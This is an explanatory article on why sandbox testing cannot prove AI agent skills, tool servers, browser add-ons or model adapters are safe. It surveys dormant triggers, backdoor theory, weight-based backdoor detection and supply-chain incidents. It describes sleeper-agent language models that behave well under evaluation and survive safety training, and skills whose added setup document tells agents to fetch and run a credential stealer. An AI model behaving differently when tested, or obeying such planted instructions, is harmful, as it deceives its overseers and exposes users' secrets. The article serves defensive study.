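# Why behavioural testing cannot prove that an extension is safe

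## What is an extension, and what does a behavioural test of one do?

An extension is third-party code, or a set of written instructions, that someone installs into an existing program to give it new abilities. The host is the program that loads the extension and gives it access to files, networks and accounts. Web browsers and code editors have been hosts for years. AI agents, which are language models that can run commands and use software tools on a user's behalf, became hosts more recently, and their extensions have multiplied fast. In January 2026, about three months after the format for agent extensions first appeared, Liu, Chen and colleagues collected 98,380 of them from two community registries that did not vet their listings (*Do Not Mention This to the User*, 2026).

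People who install extensions want to know that they are safe, and the natural check is a behavioural test. In this kind of test, also called dynamic testing, a tester runs the extension in isolation and judges it by what it does. Visual Studio Code's *Extension runtime security* lists such a test among the protections of Microsoft's marketplace for editor add-ons, which runs extensions in a "clean room" virtual machine. The result is easy to interpret if the test catches an extension sending off a password, but harder if nothing bad happens.

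### The main kinds, and whose access they use

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an AI agent reads and acts on. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the open standard for the format, requires only one file, which contains a name and a description followed by instructions in ordinary prose. According to Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, the documentation for the company's Claude models, the agent at first sees only the name and description. When a user's request matches the description, the agent reads the full instructions, and it opens other files in the folder only if the task calls for them. It runs any scripts through a command shell and receives only their output, so the scripts' code does not enter the model's context.

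A skill works with the agent's access, which is usually the user's. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Maliciousness* that installing a skill creates no new privileges but gives the skill authority to direct an agent that already has many. The skill format has an optional field listing tools that the agent may use without asking, but in at least one major agent, every tool left off the list stays available too. What a skill can reach therefore depends mostly on the host. On Anthropic's programming interface, skills run in a container with no network access. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, they have the same network access as any other program on the user's computer.

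Tool servers are a second kind of extension. Most use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. AAIF, the Agentic AI Foundation, describes three participants: the host, which is the application the user talks to; the client, a connector inside the host; and the server, which supplies tools such as a search function or a way to read files. The server is the extension. The Model Context Protocol architecture documentation notes that it can be a local process or a remote service, and its access depends heavily on which it is. A local server runs with the same privileges as the client, according to the Model Context Protocol (2025) security guidance. A remote server runs on its operator's machine, receives the data the host sends it, and can enter any accounts the user has authorised it to use. A tester can watch a remote server's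 requests and replies but not the program that produces them.

Add-ons for code editors are like local servers in this respect. Visual Studio Code runs extensions with the same permissions as the editor, so an add-on can read and write files, make network requests and start other programs. Browser add-ons are a partial exception because the browser blocks them from using permissions they haven't requested. However, Pandey and colleagues point out that studies of such systems repeatedly found developers requesting more permissions than they needed.

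### A sandbox test, step by step

The report skill is an invented example, written without harmful intent, that turns spreadsheets into reports. Its folder holds a page of instructions, a script and a document template. A user gives the agent a spreadsheet of monthly sales and asks for a report. The agent reads the instructions and runs the script, which adds up the columns, draws two charts and saves the document.

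To test an extension, a tester first installs it in a sandbox, an isolated and monitored environment. Liu and colleagues used containers, which are lightweight, sealed-off copies of an operating system, and gave each one 2 gigabytes of memory and a 60-second time limit. They put fake credentials (keys for online services and for logging in to other machines) in the containers. The report skill has no reason to use such keys, so finding one in outgoing traffic would be evidence that the skill is stealing credentials.

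Next the tester has to give the skill tasks, because most of a skill's behaviour occurs only when the agent uses it. Liu and colleagues activated skills through their documented entry points and also had a language model write requests for typical, unusual and hostile uses, based on each skill's name and description. They ran each skill three to five times with varying inputs. For the report skill, the inputs might be an ordinary sales sheet, an empty one, and one with stray commands in a cell. Browser add-ons need different inputs. Hulk, a system from 2014 that Pandey and colleagues describe, served add-ons specially made web pages that adapted as the add-on ran, and fuzzed the functions the add-on had registered to respond to browser events. Fuzzing is automated testing with very many generated inputs. Many fuzzers choose the next input using coverage, the share of the code or behaviour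 that the tests have exercised so far.

The test records what happens while the skill runs. Liu and colleagues logged network traffic, file changes, and system calls (the requests a program makes to the operating system). They recorded outgoing traffic without forwarding it.

A log only lists events, so testers need a rule or judge, called the oracle, to decide which events count as harm. Liu and colleagues used a two-stage oracle. An automatic filter first flagged skills that had sent fake credentials to an outside address, contacted undocumented domains, unpacked concealed code or unexpectedly sought administrator rights. Two researchers then reviewed the logs and code of each flagged skill, compared its behaviour with its documentation, and called it malicious only if both independently rated that verdict at least probable. Pandey and colleagues mostly used a second language model as the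 judge, from a different company than the model that had run the skill.

It is hard to separate what the skill caused from what the agent would have done anyway, because agents open shells and read settings in the ordinary course of work. Pandey and colleagues made control runs for a small part of their sample. Shell use and settings access appeared in every control run, so neither could count as evidence about the skill. They ran most of their listings once, with no control.

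The last step is the verdict. A run is clean if the tester observed no harmful behaviour. Harm may still have occurred during a clean run, because the instruments may have missed an event or the oracle may have passed it.

Static analysis examines an extension's files without running them. Liu and colleagues used it to choose which skills to run, searching scripts for 14 suspicious patterns and having a language model look for manipulative wording in the instructions. Static analysis can reveal code that no test run would reach. But code that reads stored settings looks much the same whether it is loading a preference or collecting passwords, so the researchers then ran the skills they had selected. A test run shows what an extension did on one occasion, but not what the code that didn't run could do. Of the 6,309 skills Pandey and colleagues studied, half had files suggesting that they could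 run shell commands, while about one in twelve used a shell when tested.

### Behaviour as a function

It helps to write an extension's behaviour as a function of three things:

B(input, external state, history)

B is everything that using the extension causes, including files changed, programs started, data sent and answers given. The input is what the user or host provides for a particular use. For the report skill, it is the request and the spreadsheet.

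External state is anything outside the tested package that affects its behaviour. For example, the report skill's script may call a third-party charting library or print today's date in a heading. External state also includes remote content, the machine the package runs on, and the host's language model. Two runs with the same spreadsheet can differ because of randomness in how the model generates each reply.

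History is everything the extension and its host have done and stored so far, such as earlier reports in the output folder, a settings file from last month, or notes that the agent keeps between sessions. An extension can have a history even when its protocol has no memory. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026) revision, every request is self-contained, but a server can still keep a database.

A claim that the extension is safe is a claim about all the combinations that could arise in use:

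for every input i, external state e and history h, B(i, e, h) is harmless.

Making this exact requires a specification, which states precisely what the program must and must not do. Few extensions have one, so the oracle is used in place of the specification, and the verdict can be no more reliable than the oracle.

A tester checks a finite number of combinations, which usually vary much more in some variables than in others. Suppose somebody runs the report skill on thirty spreadsheets, all on the same afternoon and each in a fresh copy of the same container. The test covers thirty values of i but only about one value each of e and h.

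### One harmful run, many clean ones

A single harmful run refutes the claim that an extension is safe, provided the oracle was right about the harm. The claim covers every combination, so the refutation stands however many other runs are clean. Clean runs cannot prove the claim while any combination remains untried. Suppose a tester has tried n combinations, and two extensions behave identically on all of them. One is harmless on every combination, while the other does damage on an untried one. Both produce the same logs, so any rule that bases its verdict on the logs and passes the harmless extension will also pass the harmful one.

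None of this depends on anyone's intentions. Suppose the report skill's script names each document after the month and, through an oversight, overwrites any file that already has that name. In a fresh container the output folder is empty, so none of the thirty test runs overwrites anything. But if a user has spent a day correcting the March report by hand, running March again on their computer destroys the corrections. The overwriting is a dormant behaviour, which means it is present in the extension but its trigger, the condition required for it to occur, has not yet been met. The trigger here is an existing file with the same name. That file is part of the history, so testing thirty more spreadsheets would not have revealed the problem.

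Researchers sometimes define harm by intent. Liu and colleagues counted a skill as malicious only if the implementation pointed to deliberate abuse, so their oracle would not have flagged the lost March report. That was reasonable for a study of attackers, but a user who wants to know whether an extension is safe also needs to know about accidental harm. The Model Context Protocol guidance on local servers lists both attackers and bugs in legitimate servers as possible causes of irrecoverable data loss. Behavioural testing cannot prove the absence of either, though malice affects the odds of detection because an attacker, unlike someone who makes an honest mistake, can choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to meet.

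Programmers knew this long before there were agents. The best-known statement of it is in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1972), where the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that program testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to ..." He drew this conclusion from an argument about a circuit in a machine at his university, which multiplied two 27-bit integers. There were 2<sup>54</sup> possible multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform a negligible fraction of them in its working life, but its users needed every one to be right because they could not know in advance which ones they would ask for.

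One failed test is enough to show that a program is incorrect, but Dijkstra (1970) complained in *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* that programmers resist this conclusion. Mathematicians accept that one counterexample disproves a conjecture, whereas a programmer whose program fails will explain that it was only a very special case.

The multiplier was comparatively easy to test because its correct answer for a given pair of numbers did not depend on the date, library updates or earlier calculations. An extension's behaviour can depend on all of these, so a safety claim about it covers more combinations, many of them outside the tester's control.

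There are two ways around the difficulty. One is to test every case, which works when there are few of them, as the software writer Hillel Wayne observes in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. The other is to use knowledge besides the test results. Dijkstra's remedy was to study the program's internal structure until one could show by reasoning that if certain cases work, all the others must too.

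A fact about the host can also support a narrower claim. Skills on Anthropic's API run without network access, so if the container works as described, the report skill cannot send a spreadsheet to an outside server from there. This conclusion does not depend on clean test runs. If the user copies the same folder into Claude Code, that reason no longer applies, and clean runs in the container cannot prove that the skill cannot send the spreadsheet out from Claude Code.

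## Why can a harmful behaviour stay hidden from every test input?

The fault that destroyed the March report depended on history. Suppose a tester removes that difficulty by starting every run from the same stored files, on the same simulated date, in the same container, with a language model that always gives the same reply to the same text. The skill's behaviour then depends only on the input. This is the easiest case to test, but there may still be far too many inputs to try.

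### Counting the inputs

Suppose the report skill's script uses one number to mark the end of the data. This works until a spreadsheet contains that number as a real sales figure. The script then treats the figure as the end of the table and deletes the rows below it. If the script stores figures as 32-bit whole numbers, a cell can hold any of 2<sup>32</sup> values, about 4.3 billion, and exactly one of them causes the deletion.

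At a million tests a second, a tester could try all 4.3 billion in about 72 minutes. If the script stores figures as 64-bit numbers, there are 2<sup>64</sup> values, and trying them all at the same speed would take about 585,000 years. Testing all 2<sup>54</sup> cases of Dijkstra's multiplier would take about 570 years.

A tester could plausibly run a million tests a second on a small piece of a script that they can call directly, but not on a skill that an agent has to read and carry out. At one minute per run, which was Liu and colleagues' limit, testing even the 32-bit values would take more than 8,000 years.

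A trigger can combine several conditions, and the number of combinations is the product of the number of possibilities for each. Two cells that each hold a 32-bit number have as many combinations as one 64-bit number, so if the deletion required a particular value in both cells, testing every combination would take 585,000 years instead of 72 minutes. A million machines could test them all in seven months, but adding a third cell would increase that to 2.5 billion years.

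The probabilities of broader conditions multiply in the same way. Suppose the script fails only on sheets that have more than 10,000 rows, use an old file format and give prices in yen. If one sheet in 50 meets the first condition, one in 20 the second and one in 100 the third, and the conditions are independent, then one sheet in 100,000 meets all three. If the offices that keep long sheets also tend to use old formats and yen, the combination is more common. A careful tester might test each condition on a separate sheet and see no failure, because the script fails only when all three occur together.

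Each extra yes-or-no condition doubles the number of combinations. Ten conditions give 1,024 combinations, which take 17 hours to test at a minute each. Twenty conditions take two years, and thirty take about two thousand years. The search is much shorter if the tester can tell when an input has met one of the conditions, which is the idea behind coverage-guided fuzzing.

### Why no finite set of tests is enough

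Faster computers would change these figures but not the logic behind them. Let P be a harmless extension, and let a tester try any finite set of inputs that leaves out at least one possible input, x. Now consider a second extension, Q:

Q(i) = P(i) for every input i other than x

Q(x) = delete the user's files

For any safe extension P, there is an extension Q that behaves the same way except on one input, where it does something harmful. Q passes every test that P passes, as long as the tests don't include that input. Whichever inputs the tester tries, the harmful one could be any of those left untested.

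Using earlier results to choose each new input doesn't solve this problem, because P and Q give the same results until the tester tries the input where they differ. Until then, the tester makes the same choices for both. Choosing at random helps only a little. Suppose the tester runs n tests on P, using any random method to choose from N possible inputs. The inputs' probabilities of being tested add up to at most n, so at least one input has a probability of n/N or less. If Q differs from P only on that input, the tester will miss the difference with probability at least 1 − n/N. For a year of tests on 64-bit values, at a million a second, n/N is about 1 in 585,000.

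A proof of safety has to rule out unlikely programs as well as likely ones. Q is arguably contrived, and most programs that pass a year of tests are probably nothing like it. The argument shows that Q exists, not that anyone is likely to have written it. But the script with the end-of-data number is a Q, and an honest programmer could write it in an afternoon.

The argument holds only if the tester knows nothing except inputs and outputs. It fails once the tester also knows something that differs between P and Q, most obviously the source code. Q's code contains an exception that P's lacks, and somebody reading it may see the exception at once. Reading the code won't always show what a program will do, since no general method can decide that for every program, but for many programs it does.

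Limiting the program's size also helps in principle. There are fewer than 2<sup>s+1</sup> programs of at most s bits, so a finite list of tests could distinguish any one of them from every rival that behaves differently, with one test for each rival. But s is about 8,000 for a one-kilobyte script, so the list could be far too long to run, and the tester would need to know where each rival differs. A size limit is also unlikely to exclude Q, because any 64-bit value fits in eight bytes.

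Restricting the language in which the author writes the extension works better. Suppose the author can only write a report's total as a weighted sum of ten cells plus a constant, and the tester knows this. Eleven tests then determine the total for every possible sheet: one with all the cells at zero, and one for each cell with that cell at 1 and the rest at zero. The tests suffice because a weighted sum can't make an exception for a single input. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites a comparable result for decision trees, models that reach an answer through a series of simple questions. That defence inspects the tree itself and runs no inputs.

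### Sorting inputs into kinds

In practice, testers sort inputs into kinds and try a few of each, such as ordinary sheets, empty sheets and sheets with stray commands in a cell. Software engineers call this partition testing. It works perfectly if, within each kind, either every input causes a failure or none does. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, call such a kind homogeneous. "Ordinary sheets" is not homogeneous for the report skill, because it includes the few sheets with the end-of-data number.

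A tester could define the kinds more narrowly until each was homogeneous. Hamlet and Taylor examined the extreme case, in which two inputs are of the same kind only if the specification requires the same output for both and the program produces the same output for both. They proved that one successful test of each kind would then show the program to be correct. But they described this partition as "in principle perfect but perfectly useless for testing." To know what all the kinds are, a tester must already know whether the program gives a wrong output anywhere, and so would not need the tests.

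Real partitions are only roughly homogeneous, so Hamlet and Taylor compared partition testing with tests chosen at random from the whole range of inputs. They extended an earlier model in which each kind of input has its own failure rate, and calculated how often each method would find at least one failure. Partition testing did only slightly better. Random testing was at least 80% as effective in every variation of that model, and in the original study's case 32 random tests did as well as 25 partition tests. Making each kind more homogeneous made little difference. Partition testing had a clear advantage only when the tester already had a good idea where the failures were and could single out small groups of inputs that were especially likely to fail.

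If a program passes one test for each of 100 kinds of input, this supports only the claim that it fails on fewer than about 1 in 25 uses. To be 99% confident that it fails less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about 4.6 million passing tests, drawn at random from the inputs that people actually use. In both cases, the program could still fail on a particular input value.

Partition testing is still useful. Hamlet and Taylor thought it was the only way to look for catastrophic failures, which may be so rare that no one sees one in ordinary use until it is too late. They suggested "suspicion testing", which concentrates on routines that the least experienced programmer wrote, that have failed before, or that were changed late in development. In the report skill, the step that deletes rows deserves many more tests than the step that draws charts.

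### When the input is free text

The user of an agent skill types a request in ordinary language, which makes the range of inputs far larger. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One of the small models Khilar studied has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows about 5.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> sequences of four tokens. Testing them all at a million a second would take 185,000 years, and testing all sequences of five tokens would take nine billion years. Most of these sequences are nonsense that no user would type by accident, which reduces the risk from honest mistakes, but an attacker can use nonsense as a trigger.

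Text is also harder than numbers to sort into kinds. Numbers have natural boundaries, such as zero or the largest value a program can store, and the branches in a script suggest others, but an instruction in prose has no branches to consult. A tester may count "Make the March report" and "Could you write up March?" as the same kind of request because they mean the same thing, but only the model's behaviour can show whether it treats them alike. Even if it does, adding a polite sentence or an unrelated question might change how it responds.

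A trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation rather than a particular phrase, as Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) note in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. The report covers a programme on hidden behaviours in AI models that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began in 2020. They concluded that such triggers, together with the number of possible texts, make traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for large language models. This conclusion is reasonable for tests that try texts and watch for harmful behaviour, but too pessimistic if applied to everything researchers can do in 2026.

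### Extensions made of model weights

An adapter is an extension made of numbers rather than code or prose. The host combines these numbers with a language model's weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training, to give the model a new skill or style. People share adapters through open repositories, much as they do agent skills. An adapter can contain a backdoor, a dormant behaviour that somebody has trained into a model along with its trigger. Anyone who downloads the adapter can see all of its numbers, but no line in the file would show them the backdoor.

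In the best-known demonstration, from 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models that were helpful during evaluation but turned harmful in a certain context, such as when the prompt gave a particular current year. According to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), such models pass standard safety evaluations because their triggers can look entirely harmless. Further training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it could survive even adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that produce bad behaviour and train the model against them. In some cases this taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safer but wasn't. These results showed that language models can hide harmful behaviour in this way, but not how hard it would be for a determined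 examiner to detect.

There is a mathematical answer to that for some models. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagined a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on a sample of past applications, but a sample will miss strange behaviour on rare ones. They proved the following:

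If one-way functions exist, then for every training procedure, an attacker can plant a backdoor so that no efficient tester who sees only inputs and outputs can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one.

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on such functions, though nobody has proved that they exist. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem, so an efficient tester cannot try every input.

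Goldwasser and colleagues' result is stronger than the argument about P and Q. Q has a single bad input, which a tester might hit by luck or guess from knowing something about Q's author. In their result, anyone who holds the secret key can turn any application into a trigger by changing it very slightly. Yet an efficient tester without the key has practically no chance of finding a trigger, however cleverly they choose the inputs.

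Their first theorem does not cover an examiner who can look for signs of the backdoor in the weights. Their second theorem does, but only for a particular way of training networks with one hidden layer, and it assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that somebody without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool such a network at least as well as the planted ones. The backdoor therefore gives its owner no special power, although an examiner still can't tell that it is there.

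Bogdanov and colleagues closed that gap for a class of deeper networks. Even an examiner with unlimited computing power and full access to the weights could do little better than guess whether one of their networks has a backdoor. Whoever holds the backdoor's key can produce pairs of different inputs that the network treats as almost identical, which nobody else can do efficiently under standard cryptographic assumptions. The theorem applies only to networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix, whose later layers stretch or shrink differences only within limits, and whose inputs are whole numbers. An adapter for an ordinary language model doesn't meet these conditions, so the theorem does not show that backdoors in adapters are undetectable.

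However, a theorem in Kaneko (2026), *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that a defender can recover some hidden triggers. Most published backdoors in language models come from poisoned data, where the attacker adds training examples that pair the trigger with the bad behaviour. The theorem covers triggers that enter the model only through the labels on such examples. If training on labelled examples can teach a model to recognise the trigger, the same method can be used to learn what the trigger is. A defender can do this with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used. In tests on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that was both effective and irrecoverable.

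Someone testing an unfamiliar adapter will struggle to get the labelled examples, because some of them must contain the trigger. A tester who had those would already have seen the harm. Kaneko's theorem is therefore most useful after an incident, or once another method has found some likely triggers.

### Finding triggers in weights

Such methods have improved a good deal, partly because backdoors in language models can respond to inputs other than the exact trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that incomplete or corrupted versions of a trigger often work too, and that in some models a single token from it is enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that quite different words could also set off the harmful behaviour. For many of these models, finding a trigger is therefore easier than the calculation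 for a single exact value suggests, since a tester only needs to come close.

How close an input must be to the trigger to set off the behaviour varies from model to model. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) produces phrases related to a suspected trigger. In a model whose trigger was a marker based on the word "deployment", the method's top-ranked group of phrases was about deployment, but none of them set off the backdoor. A tester who had tried those phrases and looked only at the answers would have seen no harmful behaviour.

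Backdoored models also tend to memorise the examples that installed the backdoor, and *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that exploits this weakness. The scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data and picks out recurring strings. It ranks these by their effect on the model's output and on its attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of a text influence the next word. For backdoors with a fixed response, it detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarm on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). It is less effective when the harmful response varies, such as when a model writes insecure code. Microsoft recommends using it as one component among several.

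Other researchers examine adapters without running them. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, trained a classifier on statistics of the weights, and it correctly sorted all the unseen test adapters for three families of models. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) perfectly separated the good and bad adapters in its own sample using even simpler measurements of size. It also reports that behavioural testing works only if the tester's prompts happen to overlap with words near the unknown trigger. But these classifiers learn from known examples of good and bad adapters, and may not carry over to others. Khilar cites a study in which performance fell from perfect for a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 0.65 for a 7-billion-parameter one, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Reese and colleagues likewise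 found that weight analysis worked best on small models.

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) trained many versions of a small model, some with a backdoor that made them write code that contacted the wrong web address. A script wrote a one-page summary of how each version's weights differed from the original's, and a large language model read the summary. The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored versions and 7 of 320 clean ones. It flagged none of 48 adapters.

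Bulut then replaced the page with a list of words that were more probable in the altered model than in the original when both ran six ordinary tasks. With this list, the reader flagged 41 of the 48 adapters, although nobody had supplied the trigger. A word can become more probable without becoming probable enough to appear in the answer. A tester who records the model's probabilities can therefore find evidence in runs that look clean to someone who reads only the text.

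A good clue to the trigger also makes ordinary testing feasible again. Khilar compared the weights of suspect models with those of the original and a few clean versions, then ranked every token in the vocabulary by how unusually the suspect model had learned to respond to it. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two small models, the top token was part of the trigger. An auditor who knows one word of a short trigger phrase can try likely completions and confirm the backdoor in minutes. Khilar also showed that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it, so a scan that finds nothing doesn't prove that a model has no backdoor.

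## What if the behaviour depends on something outside the package?

A tester can freeze a container so that its date, software libraries and language model stay the same from one run to the next. The computers on which people use extensions are not frozen, and they never matched the container. In the function B(input, external state, history), the tester tries one value of the external state, e<sub>test</sub>, while the user's computer supplies another, e<sub>use</sub>. Clean test runs are evidence about the extension's behaviour on the user's computer only if it would behave the same way in both states.

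A correct test result can go out of date if something outside the package changes after the test. The result may also never have applied to the user's computer, if the sandbox differed from that computer all along.

### What lies outside the package

The report skill could depend on at least seven kinds of external state.

| Kind of external state | Example for the report skill | Who can change it |
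|---|---|---|
| Remote content | The script downloads exchange rates from a website | Whoever runs the website |
| Dependencies | The script draws charts with another developer's library | The library's developer |
| Updates | The skill's author publishes a new version | The author, or someone who takes over the author's account |
| Server-side code | A remote tool server converts the report to another format | The server's operator |
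| Available credentials | The agent is logged in to the company's shared drive | The user |
| Other installed extensions | A second skill also handles spreadsheets | The user and the other extensions' authors |
| The AI model | A language model interprets the skill's instructions | The host's developer, or the user |

Updates differ slightly from the other cases because they replace the package itself. Strictly speaking, the user then has a new function B, which the old test did not cover. But people install and recommend extensions by name, and an update keeps the same name.

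Any of these can cause harm without anyone intending it. Suppose the report skill's last instruction is to save a copy of the report wherever the team keeps its documents. The sandbox has no shared drive, so the agent saves the copy in the output folder, and the test finds nothing wrong. With the same files, spreadsheet and request, but on the computer of someone who is logged in to the company's drive, the agent puts unreleased sales figures in a folder that every employee can open.

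The AI model matters because much of a skill is prose, which the model has to interpret. Given "tidy up the old drafts", one model might move them to another folder and another might delete them. Pandey and colleagues ran their listings with a single model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so their logs record only what the skills did with that model. A script will usually do the same thing whichever model starts it, but a different model may start it at a different time, with different arguments, or not at all.

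A more basic problem arises when an extension downloads a program from a server and runs it, because the extension's behaviour then includes whatever that program does. The safety claim covers every external state, including those in which the server sends a harmful program. So unless the host blocks the harm, the claim is false, however many clean runs there have been. The user may still come to no harm if the server never sends such a program, but that depends on what the server's operator decides in future, which running the extension today can't reveal.

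### When something changes after the test

In 2025 somebody published a tool server called postmark-mcp on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. It let AI agents send email through Postmark, a commercial service for sending email. Postmark has stated that it had nothing to do with the package, which was impersonating it. According to Koi, the security company that found the problem, versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as described. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September 2025, added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. A public malware record, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), followed on 26 September and also lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version.

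Testing version 1.0.15 would have shown an email tool that sent emails, no matter how many messages the tester sent or how unusual they were. The line that copied the emails did not exist yet, so there was no dormant behaviour to trigger and nothing for someone reading all the code to find. But version 1.0.16 was easy to catch because it copied every email. A single test message would have revealed the problem to anyone who checked the list of recipients. The agent would not have detected it, because the tool still reported that it had sent the message.

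The number of people affected is unclear. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that a fifth of them represented organisations actively using the package, and estimated that it copied 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. But ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* reports a total of 1,643 downloads before the package was removed. If that total is right, downloads can't have continued at Koi's weekly rate for much more than a week. Neither download count measures how many emails were copied. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but this did not remove it from computers where it was already installed.

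A long clean record does not rule out such a change. In December 2025 Koi described five browser add-ons from a group it calls ShadyPanda. Three dated from 2018 or 2019, including Clean Master, which had over 200,000 installs and which Google had featured and verified. In mid-2024 an update, which Chrome and Edge installed automatically, turned all five into tools for spying on the user's browsing. Someone who had tested Clean Master every day for the five years before the update would have had about 1,800 clean results, all of them correct.

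The five add-ons had more than 300,000 installs between them. Most of the 4.3 million installs reported in headlines were of five other add-ons, which Koi attributes to the same group but which had no part in the 2024 update. The Hacker News (2025) notes that the attackers may have inflated the download counts to make the add-ons look trustworthy.

After the update, each altered add-on contacted a server once an hour, downloaded a program and ran it with full access to the browser. The program that Koi examined recorded every website the user visited, but the operators could have replaced it an hour later without changing the add-on's own files. Even a tester who had the altered version would therefore have seen only what the server was sending at the time. In *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, Constantin (2026) reported a demonstration by the security firm AIR that an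 agent skill can also pass its checks while relying on remote content that may change later.

Agent skills have also changed as postmark-mcp did, and faster. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a set of skills copied from Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published under a similar name on skills.sh, a public registry. The registry first showed installs of the copies on 5 July 2026, when their files were identical to the originals. A test that day would in effect have tested the genuine skills. On 11 July the attacker added a setup document in seven places. It contained instructions for agents to fetch and run a program that collected passwords and access keys and sent them to the attacker.

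The listings kept their names and install counts, so anyone who judged the skills by popularity was relying on a reputation earned partly by harmless files. On 5 July one of the skills showed 2,264 installs. By 2 August, when the registry and the code-hosting site GitHub removed the copies, the whole set had passed 1.7 million installs, most of which must have come after the change. The total is not a count of people, because it combines several skills that refer to one another and one user can account for many installs. Zenity does not know how many victims there were.

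The same attacker also published two packages containing similar code on PyPI, the main Python package registry. An automated Amazon scanner and a security researcher reported the first in under two hours, and the researcher reported the second within an hour, but the altered skills stayed up for three weeks. This suggests that checking each new release promptly can work, and that nobody was doing it well enough for skills. An empty package will pass any behavioural test, and Zenity also found hundreds of these whose names somebody had reserved, according to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*.

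Koi and Zenity both sell security products for extensions or agents, so they have a commercial interest in alarming figures. The sequence of events in these cases matters more here than the size of the damage. For postmark-mcp, Koi isn't the only source for that sequence, because Postmark and OSV give the same version number.

### Changes that the author never makes

An extension can change even if its author does nothing, because most software depends on other people's software. Developers can pin a dependency by naming the exact version to install. If they don't, a new installation may get whatever version is current that day.

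Agent skills rarely pin all their dependencies. Of the 6,309 listings that Pandey and colleagues scanned in July and August 2026, 2,871 declared at least one dependency, and 2,830 of those left at least one unpinned. In 75 listings, a dependency came from a host prone to takeover, so an outsider might be able to replace what it serves. Pandey and colleagues checked that each dependency existed, but not that it was the one the skill's author meant, so a look-alike package would have passed.

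A test covers one combination of library versions, and if the libraries are unpinned, that combination may soon change. An unpinned dependency is not harmful in itself, and most new versions of most libraries are probably improvements, but the test did not cover them. Suppose the report skill uses 20 unpinned libraries, each with a new release every month. There will be 240 releases in the year after the test. Even if each library had only two versions in circulation, there would be about a million combinations to test.

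Honest developers can also cause damage this way. Suppose the charting library's developer changes it to clear its temporary folder after each chart, and the report skill keeps its unfinished reports in that folder. Each program works correctly when tested with the version of the other that its developer had. The reports are lost only when the old skill runs with the new library, so neither developer's tests would have caught the problem.

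A remote tool server can change with even less notice, because its operator can replace the program at any time without sending the user a new file. If the server that converts the sales report starts keeping a copy, its replies may still be identical to those the tester recorded. No test on the user's side can detect the copying, before or after the change, unless the copy later turns up somewhere.

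### When the test surroundings differ from real ones

A car is the best-documented example of a product that behaved differently in its test. US regulators limit a car's emissions per kilometre of nitrogen oxide, a pollutant that aggravates breathing problems. To certify a model, they rely on a laboratory test in which the car runs on rollers, following a fixed schedule of speeds.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-governmental organisation, paid West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted on real roads. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted three cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them over set routes in California. Two of the cars also went through the official test at a state laboratory. The three cars are called vehicles A, B and C in the report,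 and slides from the university's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019), identify them as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5.

The legal limit was 0.043 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. The cars' average emissions, in the same unit, were as follows:

| | Jetta | Passat | BMW X5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official laboratory test | 0.022 | 0.016 | not tested |
| Highway | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
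| Los Angeles streets | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| Hills | 1.51 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| San Diego streets | 1.48 | 0.68 | not tested |
| San Francisco streets | not tested | 0.82 | 0.05 |

In the laboratory, both Volkswagens emitted about half the legal limit or less. Thompson and colleagues found that on the road, the Jetta exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and the Passat by a factor of 5 to 20. Even on its cleanest route, each car emitted more than 20 times as much as it had in the laboratory.

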